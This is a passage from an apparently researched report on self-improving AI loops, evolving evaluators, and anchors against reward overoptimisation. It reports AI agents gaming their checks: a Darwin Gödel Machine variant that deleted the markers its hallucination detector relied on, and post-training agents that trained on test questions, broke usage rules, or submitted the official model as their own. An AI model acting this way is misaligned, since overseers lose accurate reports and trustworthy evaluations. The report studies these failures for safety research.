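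The better evidence that the meta agents had improved comes from testing them on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The researchers took meta agents from these runs and stopped them from changing further. Within 50 rounds, these meta agents raised a task agent's score from 0 to 0.62. The original meta agent typically produced no improvement in the same number of rounds.

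This advantage didn't clearly compound. When the meta agents could keep improving for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

The agents sometimes overcorrected. According to one agent's own notes, a version of the paper reviewer had 61% accuracy and accepted 53% of papers. Two versions later, accuracy had dropped to 52% and the reviewer was accepting 94%. The next edit added an instruction to reject borderline papers. A loop that always continues from its latest version could swing back and forth like this, but the archive lets the search return to an earlier version.

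In *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe three stages of increasing freedom. Agents first adapt to each other, then their tasks and feedback adapt as well, and finally the system revises its own way of changing, including how it evaluates results. The meta agent reaches only part of the last stage. In the main experiments, the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for picking parents stayed fixed.

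### Interfering with the evidence

A fixed scoring rule can still fail if the agent controls the rule's input. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the underlying model, which sometimes made up results for tools it claimed to have run. Their detector checked for markers that the agent's software recorded whenever a tool ran. The best possible score was 2.

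One variant scored 1.67 by making the model invent fewer results. Another scored 2 after only two edits by removing the markers the detector relied on, even though it had been instructed not to change them. The model still invented results, but the detector could no longer identify them. Because the search favors high-scoring parents, it would tend to build on the variant that had disabled the detector.

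The agent couldn't change the scoring code, and the researchers hid it from the agent during editing. They found that such tampering was more frequent when they didn't hide the code. But the detector's evidence came from code that the agent could rewrite, so the agent could do what Manheim calls filtering, which is hiding true evidence from whoever relies on it. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive, since the search would reward the edit anyway.

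The later experiments kept separate test tasks that neither the task agent nor the meta agent could see. These tasks expose variants that succeed only on the training tasks. But *Hyperagents* acknowledges that they don't stop a variant from gaming the training score that decides which agents become parents.

### Agents that train other models

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this work alone. Each agent got a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one of seven benchmarks to improve on, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor. It had to find data, write the training code and hand in a trained model. The table shows weighted averages over all the benchmarks and base models.

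| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Official assistant versions | 51.1% |

Worked examples alone achieved about two-thirds of the best agent's gain, which suggests that much of the agents' training taught the models to answer in the right format. The best agent raised the score for calling software functions from 1.5% to 75.9%, but its models scored 25.5% on graduate-level science questions, about what guessing would give.

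Agents did beat the official versions on some narrow targets. One agent trained a Google base model to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own assistant, although Google's assistant also had to be good at many other things.

A later result suggests rapid progress. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.5% on one of the four base models, compared with 4.5% for the base model itself and 44.8% for the official version. This closes 79% of the gap between those two versions. The best agent in the original test closed 36% on average, but that figure covers all four base models, so the two aren't directly comparable.

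The rules prohibited training on test questions, changing the evaluation and handing in a different model. Another language model checked each run, and any run it flagged received only the base model's score. In an extended set of runs, it raised 23 flags against five agents. Some agents had trained directly on the test questions. Others had copied them into supposedly invented practice data, or written practice data to match the questions their model had failed. After repeated failures, one agent handed in the official assistant model as its own work.

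A few cases may have been mistakes. The function-calling benchmark stores its test questions under the label "train", and one agent often used them without noticing the problem. In another case, an agent noted a ban on using a paid AI service to generate data, then broke it more than four hours later, probably because the instruction was no longer in the text it could see. One agent copied test problems and changed only the function names, which is harder to explain as a mistake.

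Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts, because Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. The evidence is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, and the model that checked the runs could have missed violations or reported false ones.

In these runs, the small model never changes the agent that trained it, so there is no loop. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) moves closer to a loop by generating practice tasks that can teach a model to do post-training. If such a model then trained its own successor, the successor would inherit any shortcuts the checks had missed.

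### Overfitting to a partner

Some agents keep a library of written skills, which are short instructions they read before acting. The agent attempts tasks, writes down what worked, and then trains while using these notes, so the policy and the library improve together. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the library changes after training. This often happens in use, because rewriting a skill is much easier than retraining a model.

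The methods examined differ in detail, but all tend to keep a change to the library if it helps the current policy. In an idealised version, each round keeps the candidate library S with the highest J(θ, S), where J(θ, S) is the success rate of a policy with parameters θ when it uses library S.

Suppose that in the last round the candidates include every possible rewording of the final library. Then any rewording would leave the policy's success unchanged or lower it, because the rule would already have chosen one that raised it. This proof is sound, but its assumption is strong because real methods try only a few candidates. It also does not determine how large the drop is.

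A small model shows how the drop can grow. Suppose each skill gives two clues to the right action, its meaning and its exact wording, and let a and b measure how informative they are. If the policy combines the clues in the best way, it succeeds with probability

N(√(a + b))

where N(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. A rewording keeps the meaning but turns the wording clue into noise. The policy still relies on that clue, so its success falls to

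N(a / √(a + b))

The next table uses a = 1 and invented values of b.

| b | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 92% | 76% |
| 3 | 98% | 69% |

The rule accepts changes that make the wording more informative to this particular policy, because they raise the policy's success. Each change makes the policy better with its own library and worse with any other phrasing. This is overfitting to a partner rather than to a fixed set of examples. The negotiating agents and pricing programs developed private conventions in a similar way.

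Feng and colleagues tested four methods on five benchmarks. A language model edited the skills in three ways: it changed the words but not the meaning, left out steps or added irrelevant ones, or replaced the advice with a wrong strategy. The policy then received the edited versions of the same skills. The table shows success rates in per cent, and the last column gives the share of the library's benefit lost under the worst of the three edits.

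| Method and benchmark | Original | Reworded | Incomplete | Misleading | No library | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, household tasks | 88.8 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 79.5 | 74.5 | 71% |
| SkillRL, online shopping | 52.4 | 51.5 | 47.4 | 51.7 | 45.9 | 77% |
| ReSkill, science tasks | 50.3 | 39.4 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 34.2 | 68% |
| ReSkill, household tasks | 76.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 | 93% |
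| Evolving-RL, web tasks | 25.2 | 23.2 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 15.8 | 52% |
| ARISE, competition mathematics | 87.4 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 54% |

In the first row, the library raises success by 14.3 points, and the worst edit removes 10.2 of those points (71%). Across the six settings, the worst edit lowers success by 4.9 to 12.6 points, or 52 to 93% of the library's benefit. Even with that edit, the library still helps a little in every setting.

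In three settings, rewording alone lowered performance more than missing steps or wrong advice did, which strongly suggests that the policy depended on the phrasing. In the other three, rewording lowered performance by only 0.9, 2.0 and 4.9 points, so the headline range overstates the effect of wording alone. Averages also hide some of the instability. Between 13 and 23% of tasks switched between success and failure after a rewording, compared with 6 to 8% between two runs with the same library.

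The researchers also tested earlier versions of each policy with the final library and its edited copies. In five of the six settings, at least one kind of edit reduced the policy's success rate by more points as training went on. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because a policy that solves only 5% of tasks can't lose 10 points. So they also measured the share of its success that a policy kept after an edit, and in the run they describe most fully, that share fell during training.

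This fits the explanation, but ordinary training on one fixed set of instructions might also make a policy depend on their wording, and comparing versions from the same run can't separate the two causes. None of the 18 combinations of edit and setting clearly improved success, but that isn't strong support for the theorem, because twelve of them involved incomplete or misleading skills, which would rarely help any policy.

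In theory, reversing the acceptance rule removes the weakness, because if each round keeps the wording with which the policy does worst, every other candidate wording works at least as well. A milder option is to train with many versions of the library, which in the small model lowers peak performance somewhat but also makes the drop smaller. Feng and colleagues tested neither remedy.

### How much carries over to AI laboratories?

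The results about optimising against a fixed score are the most likely to carry over to AI companies' own research. Agents removed the markers and trained on test questions without a second learner, and some of the agents that broke the rules were among the most capable available at the time. A company that picks new agents by benchmark scores faces the same problem, even if those agents never train their own successors.

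The collapses seen in self-training apply less directly to agents that rewrite code. They came from hundreds of small parameter updates, with a reward that depended on the model's own answers. A search over agent code can discard a failed edit, return to an earlier version and test each version on tasks with known answers. Neither code-editing system collapsed, though none of the reported runs lasted more than 200 rounds. The self-training results would be much more relevant if agents also chose the tests that decide which successor to keep.

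Any model and software that a company improves together and tests only as a pair could overfit to each other. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results are somewhat reassuring, because its best agent worked even better with a newer model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of tasks with the evolved software and 19% with the original. With o3-mini, a model from another company, the improvement was only from 23% to 33%, so part of the benefit depended on the model. Only the software could adapt in that search. If a company also retrains the model on its work with the new software, both can adapt, as the policies and libraries did. The company would then have to test the model with other software, and the software with other models, to find out how much of the gain is general.

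## Can a check from outside the loop prevent a bad outcome?

An outside check can prevent a bad outcome if it measures what people want and is strong enough to outweigh the rewards the systems give each other. An anchor is a check or dataset that no system in the loop can change. Three anchors each helped to keep a loop stable: the answer-checking program in *Cooper*, the filter that ran every program in *Survive or Collapse*, and the original data that some models reuse in every round.

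### How strong must an anchor be?

In the toy writer and judge, s is the writer's share of effort on style and w is the judge's weight on style. The bad corner (s = w = 1) and the good corner (s = w = 0) earn the same perfect score. Now suppose that people label some texts, and that their labels give style a weight of 0.3. A penalty pulls the judge toward these labels, so its objective becomes

ws + (1 − w)(1 − s) − (λ/2)(w − 0.3)²

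where λ is the strength of the anchor. The writer's slope is still 2w − 1, and the judge's slope is now

2s − 1 − λ(w − 0.3)

If the writer uses only style, then s = 1 and the judge settles where its slope is zero, at

w = 0.3 + 1/λ

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The writer keeps to style as long as w is above 0.5. The bad outcome therefore disappears only if 0.3 + 1/λ is below 0.5, which means that λ must exceed 5.

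| λ | Judge's style weight when s = 1 | Score | Does the writer keep to style? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.47 | No |

With λ = 1, the anchor changes nothing at the bad corner. With λ = 4, the anchor breaks the tie, scoring the bad outcome 0.55 and the good one 0.95. The pair still can't move from the bad outcome to the good one, since neither system gains by moving alone. With λ = 6, a pair that starts at the bad corner reaches full quality in 46 steps of the same size as before.

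A weak anchor can prevent a drift that it couldn't reverse. The pair that started at s = 0.50 and w = 0.51 ended with style alone, but any λ above about 0.1 sends it to the good corner instead. So it matters whether engineers add the anchor at the start or after the scores start to look suspicious.

The content of the labels matters as much as the strength. If the labels give style a weight h below 0.5, the required strength is 1/(0.5 − h), which is 20 at h = 0.45. If h is 0.5 or more, no strength is enough.

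### Replacing the judge only when it improves

A fixed judge becomes outdated, and a judge that changes freely can drift. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, tried a compromise. They extended the code-editing searches of the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* so that the search also edits the evaluators, under these rules:

1. The search is divided into periods called epochs. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator scores all the agents.
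2. Meanwhile, the search produces new evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known labels, such as papers that reviewers had accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on those labels. In a tie, the old one stays.
4. After a replacement, the search erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.

A short lucky streak isn't enough for an evaluator to win, because its score on the labels is a cautious estimate of its accuracy, the 5th percentile of the accuracies that are plausible given its results. Nine correct verdicts out of ten give a score of about 0.64, while 80 out of 100 give about 0.73.

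Erasure matters because evaluators have different standards. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 90% of one writer's papers, and its strict successor accepts 50% of a better writer's papers. If the search kept both results, it would favour the worse writer. In a run without erasure, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, and replacements eventually stopped. Re-marking is feasible because each epoch ends after twice as many evaluations as the one before, so even re-marking every old result each time would add at most twice the total number of evaluations.

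The first test was DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks. The coder's score came partly from the benchmark's own tests and partly from an evolving code reviewer. There were only 28 held-out tasks, of which the best coder solved 23 (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a search with fixed evaluation. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166.

Better reviewing probably doesn't explain the gain on DeepSWE. The search found its best coder after only three of its eleven reviewer replacements. Every reviewer before the last one accepted more than 80% of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts carried little information. Iacob and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that most edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared, so work on one role could also help the other.

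The final reviewer was much stricter. On patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, down from 85%, but also only 47% of the passing ones, down from 89%. The anchor had promoted a series of reviewers that did slightly better on its labelled patches, which came from other models, but this did not make them useful for judging the patches in the search.

### Papers that nobody can test

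Evolving evaluators should help more when there is no direct test of the output, as with scientific papers. The anchor in this case was a set of human-written papers with known accept or reject decisions, which could be used to test the reviewer but not the papers that the AI writer produced.

A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 21.8% of the papers from a writer evolved under a fixed reviewer. It accepted 38.8% of those from a writer evolved under changing reviewers with a similar amount of search, and 40.5% after a search about five times as long. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the second writer, but the other three also accepted more of its papers than the first writer's. So the second writer had learned more than what its own reviewer would accept. But no human reviewer read the papers, and the improvement may partly reflect preferences that AI reviewers share.

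In a separate run with a fixed reviewer, the reviewer ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, although people had accepted only half of the papers in the anchor. This perfect acceptance rate resembles the perfect score at the toy's bad corner. The fixed reviewer's accuracy on the anchor was 78%. When the search could replace its reviewer, accuracy was above 90%, though this estimate is based on fewer examples.

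The search also tried to correct reviewers that were too lenient toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluation search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate at which it accepted human ones. In the new method, the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted become a pool of examples that the next reviewers should reject. A reviewer's score is then

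½ · (accuracy on accepted human papers) + ¼ · (accuracy on rejected human papers) + ¼ · (share of the pool it rejects)

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and about 30% of AI-written ones. Removing the difference in acceptance rates reduced accuracy on human papers to 80%, compared with 88% for the lenient reviewer.

The method assumes that the earlier reviewer should have rejected every paper in the pool, and nobody checked this. Equal acceptance rates are the right target only if the two groups of papers are equally good. The pool can correct leniency when AI-written papers are worse than they look, but it would also penalise a writer that had become good.

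A similar experiment on Olympiad proofs suggests that an anchored judge can still favour the prover it evolved with. The evolved grader agreed with human grades more often than the other graders tested. It gave full marks to 12 of the 20 proofs by the prover that had evolved with it, while two outside graders gave full marks to 8 and 9. All three graders gave full marks to 11 proofs from a hand-built system. The evolved grader may have been right about the disputed proofs, but testing a pair with its own grader cannot settle this question.

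### Can small losses add up?

A replacement that looks like an improvement may be a small step backwards, because the search usually tests an evaluator on only part of the anchor. Let Q(e) be the true accuracy of evaluator e on the whole anchor and b(e) the estimate. If every estimate is within η of the truth, and the new evaluator has the higher estimate, then

Q(new) ≥ b(new) − η ≥ b(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η

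For example, with η = 3 percentage points, an evaluator with a true accuracy of 80% might have an estimate of 77%. An evaluator with a true accuracy of 74.1% and an estimate of 77.1% could then replace it. One replacement can therefore lower true accuracy by almost 6 points.

Iacob and colleagues prove that the winner of each comparison is within 2η of the best evaluator in it. The paper states this bound only for single replacements, but it implies that the total loss relative to the best earlier evaluator is at most 2η after any number of replacements, as long as that evaluator stays in the comparison. The archive keeps displaced evaluators and their results on the anchor, and old ones can return. In the DeepSWE run, the eleven replacements involved only eight different reviewers. If the search instead compared each new evaluator only with the current one and estimated both afresh every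 time, losses could add up to 60 points over ten replacements.

Testing every candidate on the whole anchor removes the problem, because η is then zero. Each replacement must get at least one more example right, so with N equally weighted examples there can be at most N replacements.

The pool of accepted papers weakens the guarantee because its contents change after each replacement, which changes how evaluators are scored. If this moves any evaluator's score by at most δ, one replacement can lower the score by up to 2η + δ, and the δ terms can add up over successive replacements because the scoring changes each time. However, the pool counts for only a quarter of the score, and the human-labelled part never changes.

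### Proofs as an anchor

For software, the outside check can be much more exact than human opinion. Ordinary tests run a program on a few inputs, so a program can pass them and still fail on others. Formal verification checks a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, which is a precise statement of the permitted inputs and the required output. A sound checker never accepts a program that breaks the specification on any permitted input.

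Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, built a self-play loop around such a checker. A proposer writes specifications, and a solver with 3 billion parameters gets ten attempts to write a program and a proof for each one. The researchers keep at most one verified solution per specification and train a fresh copy of the original model on these solutions. The proposer's instructions include example specifications, labelled from easy to impossible according to how often the solver succeeded on them. The proposer uses these examples to write new specifications at a requested difficulty, and its parameters never change.

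The table compares this loop with training on the original problems alone and with a version of the loop that also trained on solutions that failed verification. It shows the share of problems solved at the first attempt. The loop started from the problems in the first row, while the other two sets were new to it.

| Problem set | Original problems only | Self-play with checker | Self-play without checker |
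|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus | 34.5% | 65.6% | 31.8% |
| MBPP | 11.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| HumanEval | 11.0% | 16.2% | 7.8% |

Without the checker, the solver did about as well on two of the sets as it did with no new problems, and slightly worse on the third. The unchecked loop did not collapse in this experiment, but nearly all the benefit of self-play depended on verification.

The checker is sound but not complete, so it sometimes rejects a correct program. Wilf and colleagues therefore trained only on accepted solutions and did not penalise rejected ones. The answer-checking program in *Cooper* has a similar weakness.

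A proof checker also can't verify that the specification describes the right behaviour. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and someone has to notice if this requirement is missing.

The limits of an outside check matter more when a model writes the specifications. The filter in *Propose, Solve, Verify* passed only 47.7% of the distinct specifications, but it checks whether a specification is well formed, not whether anyone would want the program. People still have to decide what is worth proving, because a proposer can fill the training set with valid but pointless problems, as happened with the long "or" statements in the theorem-proving experiments.

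### Goals that a program can check only in part

Many goals have no complete specification. For example, an agent that prepares a slide show may have to change a title, preserve the other slides and make the result look good. A program can easily check the first two requirements, but not the third. One objection to anchors is that they cover only the easily checked part of what people want, so the systems can neglect the rest.

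*Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that deals with this by recording what it can't check. The system writes harder tasks for agents that use ordinary desktop software and rewrites the checking programs to match. It splits each task into separate requirements, links each one to something observable in the software, such as the value of a spreadsheet cell, and marks it as covered, partly observable or unverifiable. It doesn't allow weak substitutes, such as checking only that a file exists.

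A separate agent then produces a correctly completed version of the task without seeing the checking program's code. The program must accept this version and reject the starting state. The two agents also review each other's work for missing requirements and wrong expected values. The virtual machines, the tools that read the software's state and the rules for approving a new check stay fixed.

People reviewed 400 attempts by one agent, Kimi-K2.6, over four rounds. Their verdicts matched the evolved checks 84% of the time overall, rising from 81% to 89% across the rounds. The two disagreed mainly because the tools couldn't read all of the software's state or a check covered only part of the task.

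The rise in agreement is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because the tasks also became harder. The agent fully passed 41% of the tasks in the first round and 19% in the fourth. Two judges who approved attempts at random at these rates would agree 52% of the time in the first round and 69% in the fourth. If the human reviewers approved about as many attempts as the programs did, the checks may have become only slightly more accurate.

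These results show that checks can change over four rounds and stay close to human judgement. But the human verdicts served only to evaluate the checks, not to select them. The agents also never trained on the scores, so nothing pushed them to exploit gaps in the checks. A loop that trained on these scores would need continued human review.

When a goal can't be fully checked, people can still test the judge against examples they have labelled themselves, as Iacob and colleagues did with papers. This covers more of the goal than a program could, but the result then depends on those labels.

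### Can the systems overfit a small anchor?

Human labels are expensive, so anchors tend to be small, and a search that tests many evaluators on the same examples can pick one that was just lucky. Suppose 50 evaluators are each right 80% of the time, and all of them mark the same 100 examples. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 89%. Evaluators that descend from each other make similar errors, so the real effect would usually be smaller. The 2η bound does not protect against this, because it concerns accuracy on the anchor's own examples.

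The standard safeguard is to keep a second set of labels that the search never uses. Iacob and colleagues do this, and they also hide the results on the first set from the agents that edit the code. The second set can reveal overfitting, but if engineers repeatedly use it to decide which run to keep, it becomes part of the selection too. Using fresh labels in every round avoids this but requires more labelling.

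A larger anchor also doesn't help if its examples differ from what the evaluator has to judge. The DeepSWE reviewers judged the labelled patches better than their predecessors did, but still accepted most of the faulty patches in the search. A better approach is to take examples from the loop's latest outputs and get their labels from outside the loop, as *Cooper* does.

### What if chatbots write the human labels?

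Human labels are an anchor only if people produce them. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media that several contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* gives more details of the investigation. Some of the projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. 404 Media interviewed three, and two of them said people had been fired for this reason. One said it happened "all the time".

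Mercor, a company that supplied two of these workers, said it forbids the use of language models and removes anyone it catches. Catching them is difficult, though. The guidelines tell auditors not to use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable, and to look for signs such as repetitive phrases and unusually fast work.

Workers gave similar accounts to New Scientist, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* ("'Inbreeding' in artificial intelligence"). One said the practice was very widespread and only the most careless get caught, because anyone else can tell the chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Another had used AI for the work himself before he was promoted to catch others who did.

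These are accounts from a few anonymous workers, and they don't show what share of labels comes from machines. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that total dependence on AI-generated data is a worst case that probably doesn't happen in practice, and that even 10% human data is enough to avoid collapse. This fits the finding that models tend to degrade much less when they keep some real data. But Lee was talking about the data that a model learns to imitate, and an anchor serves a different purpose.

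The toy example shows why. Suppose a share c of the labels comes from machines and the rest from people who give style a weight of 0.3. If the machine labels copy the current judge, they don't move it. The human labels then provide only a share 1 − c of the anchor's strength, so λ must exceed 5/(1 − c). If the machine labels instead come from a separate chatbot that gives style a weight of 0.8, they move the target. The average label then gives style a weight of 0.3 + 0.5c, so λ must exceed 1/(0.2 − 0.5c).

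| Share of machine labels | Strength needed if they copy the judge | Strength needed if they favour style |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 20% | 6.25 | 10 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 20 |
| 40% | 8.3 | No strength is enough |
| 90% | 50 | No strength is enough |

With 10% human labels, the anchor therefore fails completely in one case and needs ten times its original strength in the other. The weight of 0.8 is invented, and a chatbot with better taste than the average contractor could improve the labels. But an error shared by all the machine labels does more damage than copying, and strengthening the anchor only pulls the judge harder toward the wrong target.

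In this model, careless human labellers do less harm than a biased chatbot. A contractor who trained AI models for several companies told 404 Media that they sometimes chose answers at random. Random labels favour neither style nor quality, so they raise the required strength by the same factor as labels that copy the judge. The contractor also sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose, which is more harmful than choosing at random because those labels favour worse answers.

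Developers can protect an anchor by mixing in examples whose correct labels they already know, or by having a few trusted experts label it under supervision. Both methods reduce the number of labels developers can afford, which makes overfitting more likely. If a program or proof checker can produce the labels, none of them can come from a chatbot, but people still have to write the specification themselves.

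## Does it help to limit how hard or how fast the systems optimise?

Limits can reduce the damage a loop does and give people more time to notice it, but they don't correct the loop's direction. Suppose neither system in the toy writer and judge example may move more than 0.2 from its starting point, and the writer starts at s = 0.50. A drift toward style can then lower quality no further than 0.3, but the limit also stops a drift toward quality at 0.7. Engineers also have to measure the limit from the same starting point throughout, because if they reset that point every round, the total movement can keep growing.

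### A KL penalty over many rounds

For a policy π and a reference model π₀, training with a KL penalty maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β is the weight of the penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise this objective, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives the best policy:

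π₁(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An extra point of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when β = 1, but only 1.1 times as likely when β = 10.

Now suppose that each round's policy becomes the reference for the next round, and the reward stays the same. The second round multiplies the probabilities by the same factor again, which gives e^(2r/β), and after T rounds

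π_T(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(T·r(y)/β)

Repeated selection by users led to the same formula with β = 1. Ten rounds with β = 1 therefore allow as much optimisation as one round with β = 0.1.

For example, suppose an overrated answer has a 1% chance under the original model and earns one point more than any other answer. With β = 1, if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the answer's chance rises to 2.7% after one round, 60% after five and 99.6% after ten. If the original model remains the reference, the chance stays at 2.7% however many rounds there are. Someone who checked each round separately would see only small changes, because the KL divergence between one round's policy and the next is never more than 0.13. After ten rounds, however, the divergence from the original model is 4.6.

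If the evaluator learns between rounds, the exponent is the sum of the rewards from all the rounds, divided by β. Errors that persist across rounds add up, but errors that vary partly cancel, so moving the reference is less risky when the evaluator gets new, correct labels in every round.

It can still go wrong, as it did for the policy that never recovered in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. As a compromise, they also tried starting each round from a point between the previous round's start and its result. On average the gold score improved steadily over four rounds, but the runs that had overoptimised badly still didn't recover. Restarting from the original model avoids this problem but can't build on earlier optimisation.

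### When rare errors are enormous

A penalty for moving away from the original model can also fail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a proxy that equals the true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and achieving no more true value than it does.

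Such a policy very rarely gives an answer that the proxy overrates enormously. Suppose the policy has a 10/t probability of giving an answer with an error above t. This adds about 10 or more to the average score, whatever t is. The table shows the approximate KL divergence for two assumptions about how rare these answers were originally.

| t | New chance | KL divergence if the original chance was 1/t³ | KL divergence if it was e^(−t) |
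|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case (1/t³), the policy can gain its extra score with almost no penalty. In the light-tailed case, the penalty is always about the same. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit.

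In tests of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, most of the evidence pointed to light tails. The researchers also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the reference policy and gain less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out text that the model overrates more. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist close to the reference policy, and training might never find them.

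A light-tailed reward model can still lead to overoptimisation, as it probably did in the work of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that work depended on the true value, so that the features the proxy overrated also made the answers worse. They note that a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. However, models trained on majority voting collapsed even though that reward is bounded.

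### Quantilisers

A KL penalty limits an average, so it can allow a huge change in the probability of one rare answer. In the first row of the table, the heavy-tailed policy makes its overrated answers ten million times as likely. A quantiliser limits the change in probability for every action. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results.

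A quantiliser needs a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by their expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the trusted probabilities. Each action in that top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. For any cost that is never negative,

expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

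If one in 1,000 trusted actions would cause a disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.1 causes one at most 1% of the time. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are dangerous. MIRI reports that quantilising is the best strategy among those with this kind of guarantee, but that it depends strongly on which trusted distribution is chosen.

The guarantee weakens quickly in a loop. If each round's outputs become the next round's trusted distribution, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely in any one round, but over T rounds the bound is

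1/q^T

With q = 0.1 and T = 3, the bound is a factor of 1,000, and the chance of disaster in the example can reach 100%. This happens if the disastrous actions have the highest scores, because only they remain after three rounds of selection. To keep the total factor at 10 over ten rounds, each round would need q ≈ 0.79, which means discarding only the lowest-scoring 21% of actions. Engineers could instead use the original distribution in every round, which keeps the bound at 1/q but stops the system from building on its own improvements.

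Manheim accepts that quantilisers can help to prevent accidental overoptimisation, but says they are no defence against exploitative agents or failures caused by interaction.

In an invented example, three agents each have a risky move that makes up a tenth of their trusted behaviour, and the system breaks only if all three make it at once. Under the trusted distributions, this happens one time in 1,000. If the risky move has the highest score, three quantilisers with q = 0.1 make it every time. That makes each agent's risky move only ten times as likely but the joint failure 1,000 times as likely. Testing one quantiliser alongside two agents that follow their trusted distributions would show a failure rate of only 1%.

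### Stopping early

If the proxy is useful at first and harmful later, engineers can stop before the harm begins. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for when to stop. They represent a policy as a point whose coordinates show how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction in this space, and θ is the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

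Suppose that the next training step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. The angle between the step and the true reward is at most φ + θ. If that is more than 90°, the step might lower the true reward, so training should stop once

cos φ < sin θ

Engineers can measure cos φ, which is the proxy reward gained by a change in the policy divided by the most that any change of the same size could gain. If θ is at most 30°, they should stop optimising when this ratio falls below 0.5. The ratio starts high because the policy can at first move in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. It falls as the policy reaches limits, such as already taking an action every time, and has to move along them instead.

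The experiments used small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. This never happened with the rule, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss occurs because the rule has to stop optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

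The rule is harder to use in a loop. A retrained evaluator has a new θ, and if the assumed limit on θ is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgements as an outside check to estimate θ, but a loop would need new judgements after each retraining. Shafayat and colleagues used a less demanding outside check, a small labelled sample, to find the peak of self-training. Early stopping also assumes that the proxy starts out useful. In the toy pair that starts with a slight lean toward style, quality falls from the first step, so no stopping point is better than not training at all.

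### Using several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the results. Suppose three models score a bad answer 0, 0 and 6. Their average is 2, so a policy gains less by exploiting the third model's mistake. Taking the lowest score gives 0 and removes the incentive. If all three models mistakenly score the answer 6, both methods give 6.

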